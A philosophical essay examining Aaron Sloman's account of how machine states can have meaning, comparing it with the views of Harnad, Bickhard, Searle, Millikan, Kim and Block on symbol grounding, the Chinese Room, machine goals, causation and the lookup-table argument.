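In Sloman's account, a condition gets its meaning from how its truth or falsity affects which action the system selects. He contrasted this with the idea that a structure means whatever it is correlated with in reality. Suppose a fire alarm contains the rule "if there is a fire, sound the siren", and the building doesn't catch fire in twenty years. The condition "there is a fire" has been stored in the alarm all that time while there was no fire, but it doesn't mean "there is no fire". Conditions in control systems are often false, and there would be little point in checking one that was always true.

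Someone who favours correlation could reply that we should look at the smoke detector's signal, not the stored condition, because the signal varies with what is happening in the building. But if burnt toast has set off the detector ten times and fire never has, the signal correlates with toast. Philosophers call a general version of this difficulty the disjunction problem. Bickhard illustrates it with a state that is supposed to represent cows but also occurs when someone sees a horse on a dark night. If the state means whatever regularly produces it, it means "cow or horse on a dark night", and the person who took the horse for a cow was not wrong.

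The philosopher Jerry Fodor tried to solve this by noting that the dependence runs only one way. Horses produce the state only because cows do, but cows would produce it even if horses never did. Bickhard's counterexample is a poison that mimics one of the body's own chemical messengers. The poison can trigger a cell only because the messenger can, so the dependence again runs one way, but nothing in the cell represents the messenger. Fodor's condition might distinguish correct from mistaken representations once we have some, but it can't explain what makes a state a representation.

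Sloman's causal definition of "S means that P is the case" has a similar weakness. It requires S to cause certain actions only if P is the case. When toast sets off the alarm, the system acts although there is no fire, so on a strict reading its condition never meant that there was a fire. Sloman's phrase "in certain contexts" lets us exclude contexts in which the alarm is malfunctioning, but then we need a standard for malfunctioning that doesn't rely on what the condition is supposed to mean.

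A further puzzle is how a computer could distinguish truth from falsehood. Programmers usually let 1 stand for "true" and 0 for "false". A circuit for "and" gives 1 only when both its inputs are 1. If we instead read 0 as "true" and 1 as "false", the same circuit gives "false" only when both inputs are "false", which makes it a circuit for "or". If we reinterpret every other operation in the same way, all the machine's logic still works, so its formal operations can't determine which symbol means "true".

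Sloman found the difference between true and false in what the rest of the system does. A system may check its stored statements and reject some of them, so that "true" becomes associated with surviving the checks. It may also adopt the convention that storing a statement without a label counts as accepting it. Or it may have desires of its own and use its beliefs to plan how to satisfy them, and such plans are generally more likely to succeed when the beliefs are true. Sloman admitted that this connection is loose, since a true belief can lead to disaster when the system combines it with a false one. The link with desires is still the most convincing of the three, because it explains why the difference should matter to the system.

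### Memory addresses, Joe Smith and numbers

The environment can affect reference even inside a computer. Suppose a machine has 1,000 memory locations, numbered from 0 to 999, and one of its programs contains the address 1500. The program can add one to this address or compare it with another, but the address refers to nothing because location 1500 does not exist. If an engineer installs enough memory, the address gains a referent without any change to the program. The address can therefore play the same role in the program whether or not it refers to anything.

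A belief about a particular person needs a relation to that person. Suppose two men called Joe Smith both have red beards and drive buses, and Anna has met only one of them. Everything she believes about Joe may fit both men, but her beliefs are about the one she met. Sloman argued that without some causal link to him, she could have only general thoughts, such as that some bus driver has a red beard.

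The link between a control state and what it is about needn't be direct. Sloman imagined two programs that both communicate with people through a screen and keyboard. One also has cameras and mechanical arms. The other has the same internal machinery but lacks the parts needed to operate cameras or arms. He thought the second program could still refer to the Tower of London, because people who have seen the Tower could tell it about the building. He compared the program to a blind and paralysed person who can talk and listen, and to palaeontologists who study animals they will never meet. A language model trained only on text has a similar indirect link to the Tower, but Sloman required internal machinery rich enough to support seeing and acting. Whether training on text produces such machinery is a separate question, so his example doesn't settle whether the model can refer to the Tower.

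A mind that only explored number theory wouldn't need even an indirect link to the physical world. On Sloman's account, a symbol refers to a number if it belongs to a set of symbols that the system uses for counting, adding and so on. A computer does this when it counts its own operations, and Sloman compared its grasp of number words to a young child's. Such a mind could also be wrong. Suppose it conjectures that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. This is true for every n from 0 to 39, but when n is 40 the result is 1681, which is 41 × 41. The mind can discover its mistake by calculating, without observing the physical world.

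### Does every symbol need grounding in the senses?

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that systems which only manipulate symbols face a "symbol grounding problem". He compared them to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad asked how symbols could have meaning for the system itself, rather than meaning that is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", a phrase quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024). *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that his target was narrower than Searle's, because he was criticising only AI based on symbols. He also thought that the problem had a solution.

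Harnad's solution begins with perception. A system needs analogue copies of what its senses receive, which let it judge how similar two things are, and representations of the features that members of a category share, which let it identify them. These copies and representations ground a basic set of symbols. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that Harnad expected the system to build the rest by combining symbols. In his example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what "zebra" means from a description.

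The number theorist has meaningful symbols and no senses, which seems to show that we can't extend Harnad's requirement to every kind of symbol. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) presents the traditional problem as one about how symbols acquire a causal link to what they refer to, but a symbol can't have a causal link to the number seven, because numbers don't cause anything. The number theorist doesn't refute Harnad if, as *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents* (2015) says, he was concerned with reference to physical things rather than the general problem of how anything can be about anything.

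Harnad might still ask why the number theorist's symbols are about numbers and not some other system with the same structure. Sloman has a good answer for mathematics, because there may be nothing more to being the number seven than having a certain place in that structure. The usual axioms of arithmetic also fit some structures containing extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones, but human mathematicians have the same difficulty, and their senses don't solve it. The answer doesn't work for cats, because something could have the same place in a structure as a cat without being one.

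Sloman and Harnad disagree more directly about physical things that we can't observe. Harnad's method works well for "zebra", but it is hard to see how to build "electron" by combining symbols for things we can see and touch. Sloman thought that a theory partly defines its own terms through their connections with one another, and that the theory as a whole connects to reality only at scattered points. He noted that physicists can't define Einstein's concept of mass in Newton's terms. Similarly, someone blind from birth can learn much of what colour words mean from their connections with words such as "surface", "stripe" and "pattern". Sloman's account fits these cases better, but it leaves many meanings partly indeterminate. He accepted this as inevitable for any language about an external world.

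### Bickhard's demand for detectable error

In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, Bickhard argues that Harnad's solution fails for a different reason. He says a sensory copy is only another correspondence between something inside the system and something outside it. An observer who can see both may use the correspondence to interpret the system, but the system would already have to represent the outside thing to know what its internal state corresponded to.

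Bickhard therefore requires that a system be able to detect when its own representations are wrong, not just that they can be wrong. Suppose a frog flicks its tongue at a pebble. A biologist might call this a mistake because the state that triggered it evolved to help frogs catch flies. But the frog can't consult its evolutionary history, so only the biologist can apply this standard. Bickhard concludes that theories that define error this way don't explain how anything is a representation for the frog.

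In his alternative, a system first interacts with its environment and ends up in one of several internal states. Suppose state A points to one strategy and state B to another. If the system is in state A and uses the first strategy, it in effect predicts that the strategy will work in this environment. If the strategy then produces none of the internal results the system was set up to expect, that failure is an event inside the system, which can respond by trying something else or by learning. On this view, the frog represents an opportunity to flick its tongue and eat, not the fly as such.

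Sloman's 1985 list already included a similar condition, that a system can detect and correct errors in its stored symbols. For example, it might notice that two descriptions are inconsistent and work out which to reject. Bickhard could object that this only checks representations against other representations, and two consistent descriptions may both be false. But Sloman also mentioned programs that check whether a plan's assumptions are still true while carrying it out. If a robot turns a handle and the door doesn't open as expected, its plan has failed in the way Bickhard requires. Error detection also helps with the fire alarm. If the alarm has a heat sensor and cancels the siren when there is smoke but no heat, its own workings provide some basis for treating burnt toast as a false alarm.

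Bickhard's account is closer to Sloman's than his criticism of rival theories might suggest. Both say that a system's dealings with its environment limit what its states could be about, much as a set of axioms limits what it could describe. The main difference is that Bickhard thinks a system must be able to detect its errors to represent anything, while Sloman treats this ability as one condition among many. A mechanical thermostat with a match under it can't discover that its reading is wrong, so Bickhard would deny that the reading represents anything for the thermostat. Sloman could agree that the reading lacks a richer kind of meaning and still call it belief-like.

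However, detecting an error doesn't always reveal what a representation is about. When the frog gets no meal, the failure alone doesn't show whether its target was a pebble or a fly that escaped. And if Anna runs into the other Joe Smith, he may return her greeting and chat about his bus route exactly as she expects, although he isn't the man she has in mind. Bickhard accepts that interactive representations don't pick out a unique object, and even counts this as a strength. It may be one for a frog, which can eat any fly. But Anna's belief is about one particular man, and we still need her causal connection with him to explain that.

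## Whether a machine's meanings are its own and can cause anything

A biography of Joe Smith is connected to Joe through its author, but its meaning is derivative, because it means something only to the people who understand it. Critics of AI think the same is true of computers. If they are right, an artificial control system could meet Sloman's conditions for reference and its states would still mean nothing to the system.

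### Searle's Chinese Room

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responded to programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Most readers will say he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't mention this. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a description of what usually happens in restaurants.

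Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. Using the rules, he identifies symbols only by their shapes and chooses which ones to hand out in response to those that come in. The people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and the symbols he hands back "answers", but he doesn't know this. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand Chinese.

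Searle argued that he does everything a computer does when it runs the program, that he doesn't understand the stories, and that the computer has nothing extra that would let it understand them. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, and that any meaning a computer seems to have is only in the minds of the people who program and use it.

Sloman replied that a working computer uses some information itself. Its operating system, for example, keeps a list of waiting programs, records how long each has run, and uses these records to choose the next one, even when nobody is there. Most users don't know the records exist. A filing cabinet could contain the same list, but the list wouldn't affect what the cabinet did. Sloman therefore thought that the computer itself attaches a primitive kind of meaning to such records, as it does to its memory addresses.

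Searle held that an adding machine understands "exactly nothing". He thought we say that an automatic door "knows" when to open only because our tools are extensions of our own purposes. He added that people could treat what goes into and out of his stomach as information too, if they wanted to.

People can't choose what a memory address does. If an engineer decides to read address 250 as a name for Paris, the machine will still go to location 250. Searle could reply that this is a fact about causes and has nothing to do with meaning, but the Chinese Room doesn't support that reply. When a rule tells the man in the room to take a card from drawer 250, he supplies the meaning of "drawer 250" himself, because he understands English. In a computer, the circuits link the address to the location. The man's ignorance of Chinese therefore doesn't show whether the circuits give the address a simple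 meaning.

Sloman's success here is modest, because an address could have meaning for the computer even if the word "hamburger" in Schank's program had none. Sloman found it implausible that the story programs of his time could really think about parties or murders. He and Searle disagreed about whether the computer understood a little or nothing at all, and whether a better program could make it understand more.

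### The right causal powers

Sloman conceded Searle's point that a mind needs machinery with the right causal powers. A person carrying out millions of steps by hand would get tired or bored and make mistakes, so one state wouldn't reliably lead to the next. But Searle meant the brain's power to produce understanding, which he thought came from its biology, though he allowed that Martians might have the same power with a different chemistry. A tireless Searle who never made a mistake still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Sloman's concession doesn't answer Searle's main point.

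Defenders of AI often say that the whole system of the man, the rules and his scraps of paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Sloman thought that if Searle faithfully ran a sufficiently rich set of programs, a second collection of mental processes would occur in him without his knowledge. Searle's answer assumes that he would know about any understanding his own activity produced, but people don't know about everything that goes on in their heads. For example, they can judge how far away a car is without being able to say how. Sloman's reply shows that Searle's sincere denial wouldn't settle the matter, but it doesn't show that the second collection of mental processes would exist.

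### Can a machine own its goals?

Sloman accepted that a list of waiting programs lacks an important part of human understanding, which is that what we understand matters to us. Someone who reads that her train leaves in four minutes starts to run, but a program can print the departure time correctly without having any reason to care about it. Sloman wrote in 1985 that information can matter to a machine only if it has desires and preferences of its own. A critic will say that a machine can't have its own desires or preferences, because any goals it has came from its programmer.

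Sloman's answer depends on how the machine gets its goals. It needs "motive generators", parts that create or change goals. Whenever someone trips, for example, a generator in a household robot might create the goal of clearing the floor. The robot also needs "motive comparators" to choose between conflicting goals, such as clearing the floor and letting the baby sleep. Other parts create new generators and comparators, so experience can change both the goals the robot forms and how it ranks them. Two robots that left the factory identical may have quite different goals after ten years in different homes, and nobody could find either robot's goals by reading the original program.

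Sloman argued that this undermines the claim that a machine can have only the desires of its programmer or user. A machine without such parts could still be a slavish servant, but he didn't think anyone could trust it to manage a large company or look after children.

Sloman is right that a system can own its later motives even if it was given its first ones. Children don't choose their genes or their upbringing either. But long experience isn't enough for ownership. Suppose the spring in a thermostat weakens over ten years until the thermostat keeps the room at 18 degrees instead of 20. Nobody chose 18 degrees, but it still isn't the thermostat's own goal in any interesting sense. A cult can also spend years changing what a recruit wants, and we may doubt that the resulting desires are really hers. A better condition is that the system's existing beliefs and motives help determine which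 changes it keeps. Sloman's comparators could help make that selection, but ownership would then be a matter of degree.

The critic may still insist that nothing matters to a robot unless it has feelings. Sloman considered someone who focuses on their own pain and asks whether a machine really has *this* experience. He compared this to pointing at a spot in the air and asking whether one's finger will be in *this* location in five minutes. Because the Earth moves, the question about location has no answer until we specify what the location is relative to. Sloman thought the question about the machine was similarly confused, and was ultimately an ethical question that calls for a decision about how to treat the machine.

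The comparison is weak because physics explains why "this location" is incomplete, but no comparable theory shows that "this pain" is. The ethical decision also seems to depend on the factual question, since whether the machine can suffer is one of the main things we would want to know.

### Must beliefs have an evolutionary history?

Another objection is that only products of evolution can have beliefs. One argument for this is that a false belief has failed to do what it is supposed to do, and only natural selection can give something a purpose that doesn't come from a designer's intentions. A machine's "beliefs" would therefore be true or false only by its designer's standards.

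Sloman regarded the view that only evolved creatures have beliefs as a restriction on the use of the word "belief". If we accept the restriction, we can say that a robot has belief-like states instead. The robot still avoids the stairs because one of these states represents them as being there. Two systems with the same design will work in the same way, even if one evolved and the other was built in a factory.

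The philosopher Ruth Millikan has defended historical accounts much better than this reply suggests. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function because pumping helped our ancestors survive and so explains why we have hearts. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function, which is why we can say it is malfunctioning. We couldn't say this if its function were whatever it does now.

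Millikan applies the same idea to representations. The state that triggers a frog's tongue represents food because catching food kept the mechanism in existence, even if pebbles are most of what triggers it today. Sloman lacked an independent standard for saying that the fire alarm was malfunctioning when toast set it off. Millikan's theory provides one, so the dispute isn't only about words.

Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment shows a strange consequence of Millikan's theory. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles a molecule-for-molecule copy of Davidson, which walks to his house and starts work on an article. Because the copy has no evolutionary history, Millikan's theory implies that it has no beliefs, at least at first. Sloman could say that the copy finds the house because of a state that does everything Davidson's belief about the route did. This seems to explain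 fully how the copy gets there.

But Sloman couldn't dismiss history entirely. He had argued that Anna's belief is about one Joe Smith and not the other because she has met only one of them. By the same reasoning, Swampman's thoughts aren't about Davidson's friends, because it has never met them. So history helps determine which individuals a state is about, even if it isn't needed to explain how the state works.

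Millikan's theory also doesn't support the claim that only evolved creatures can have beliefs. It requires that something exist because of what earlier versions of it did, and natural selection isn't the only process that can meet this requirement. A robot might keep a way of classifying floors because it had helped the robot avoid falls. That way of classifying floors would have a function based on its past usefulness to the robot, even though a designer built the mechanism that let the robot learn.

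### Can events in a virtual machine be causes?

A state could mean something to a machine and still have no effects of its own. Some philosophers think that only physical events are causes, and that when a desire seems to make someone act, only events in the brain cause the action. On this view, the paragraphs in a word processor would have no effects either.

In the 1994 paper, Sloman distinguished a mind's hierarchy of control from its hierarchy of implementation. A long-term attitude may control a momentary desire, but both are states of the same virtual machine. Implementation relates that machine to whatever it runs on. In a word processor, for example, data structures in the program implement paragraphs, patterns in the memory cells implement the data structures, and electrical charges implement the patterns.

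Philosophers have a related notion, supervenience. Facts of one kind supervene on facts of another if the first can't differ unless the second do too. The number of paragraphs in a stored document supervenes on the state of the computer, because two computers in the same physical state, running the same program, can't store different numbers of paragraphs. The reverse isn't true, since computers with very different chips can store the same document. Supervenience concerns only how the two levels vary together. To understand an implementation, we also need to know how the lower level produces what happens at the higher one.

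Sloman pointed out that software engineers routinely explain events in virtual machines by other events in virtual machines. Suppose a document loses its last line whenever someone deletes a footnote. An engineer finds that the program renumbers the footnotes before updating the page length. She fixes the fault by swapping the two steps, which a list of every voltage in the computer would not have helped her do.

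The philosopher Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument challenges the idea that such explanations identify real causes. Suppose a user inserts a sentence on page three and the last line moves to page four. The movement consists of physical changes in the computer, and these changes have a sufficient physical cause. An event doesn't have two separate sufficient causes, except in unusual cases such as two marksmen hitting the same victim at once. So if the insertion is something over and above the physical events that implement it, it doesn't cause the line to move.

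The success of the engineers' explanations doesn't by itself refute this. We can predict where a car's shadow will be from where it was a moment earlier, but the shadow's earlier position doesn't cause its later one. Kim would need to show that the inserted sentence, like the shadow, helps predict what follows without causing it.

James Woodward's interventionist account of causation offers a way to tell them apart. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X, in a way that affects Y only through X, would change Y. If someone shines a lamp on the wall and briefly removes the car's shadow, the next shadow appears where it would have anyway. But if the user inserts a sentence, the last line moves. If the operating system moves the same text to different memory cells, the line stays where it is, so the layout depends on the text in a way that it doesn't depend on the particular cells.

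Critics reply that nobody can change the text while keeping the computer's physical state the same, so this isn't a clean test of the text's own effect. Woodward answers that a test of causation shouldn't require us to hold fixed something that has to change when the text does. His answer is reasonable if a cause is whatever makes a difference to its effect. It won't satisfy someone who thinks a cause must physically produce its effect, because the physical events alone still produce the effect.

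Kim's later view was more compatible with Sloman's account than Kim's argument suggests. He came to hold that if we can define a mental state by its causal role, each instance of it has the causal powers of the physical state that fills the role. Beliefs and desires could then be causes, though he thought the felt qualities of experience remained a problem. Sloman defines his substates by their causal roles, so he can keep his explanations if he accepts that, in any particular case, the desire and the physical state that fills its role aren't two competing causes.

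That answers the general objection, but it doesn't show that human desires are like paragraphs in a word processor. Engineers know how a computer implements paragraphs because people designed it to, but nobody has a comparable account of how a brain implements the desire to catch a bus.

### The giant lookup table

Behaviourists would avoid these questions about inner causes by defining mental states in terms of behaviour. On a simple version of this view, anything that behaves exactly like a thinker is a thinker. Sloman's counterexample is a huge lookup table, a kind of device the philosopher Ned Block had described in 1981.

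Suppose a machine had a table of every possible conversation up to a certain length, with a sensible next reply stored for each. When a message arrived, the machine would find the conversation so far and print the stored reply. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^80 possible sequences of just 20 words, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could build the table, but if it existed, the machine could give the same answers as an intelligent person.

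The machine only finds an entry in a table and prints it, so whoever wrote the table did the thinking. Sloman concluded that whether something has a mind depends on its design as well as its behaviour. Searle agreed that behaviour isn't enough, although he didn't think the right program would be enough either.

In 1985, Sloman gave a more practical argument against relying on such a table. A programmer with extraordinary foresight might anticipate every question in a set of tests, but the table could still fail on the next one. No finite set of tests can show how a system would respond to everything else. This justifies caution about real machines, but it doesn't apply to the complete table, which has a suitable reply to every conversation within its limit.

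The better reason to deny that the complete table thinks is that it lacks the substates Sloman's account requires. If Anna learns that Joe Smith has moved to Leeds, one change in her beliefs affects her answers to hundreds of questions about where to send his letters, how long a visit would take and whether he still drives the same bus. The table has no single state that does this, so someone would have to rewrite each relevant entry separately.

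A definition of thinking should apply to imaginary cases too, so a behaviourist can't save theirs by objecting that the table would be too large for the universe. But the table's size means that behaviour can be good evidence in practice. A machine of feasible size that copes with a huge range of new questions can't store a separate answer for each, so it must contain some structure that it reuses. We can't tell exactly what that structure is from the machine's behaviour alone.

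Sloman admitted that his view has a serious drawback. If mental states depend on an internal design, they can be very hard to infer from behaviour, because different designs can behave alike and some states may never affect behaviour at all. Looking inside the machine may not help much. An operating system can scatter one page of text across a computer's memory and move the pieces while the user is typing. Someone who could measure every charge in an unfamiliar computer might not discover that it was running a word processor, and would find it even harder to locate a particular page.

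This makes Sloman's own claims about minds difficult to test. Two psychologists might agree on everything a mourner does and everything a brain scan shows, and still disagree about whether a separate mechanism is acting to redirect her attention. They could look for situations in which minds with and without that mechanism would behave differently, such as exhaustion or doing two things at once, but they would first need theories precise enough to make different predictions.

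We have the same problem with other people, whose design we don't fully know either, but we can at least rely on their bodies and brains being similar to ours. Searle thought that this kind of similarity was partly why we find it natural to attribute mental states to apes and dogs. We can't rely on it for a machine with an unfamiliar design, so on Sloman's account we would need to know how the machine works before we could be confident that it understood anything.
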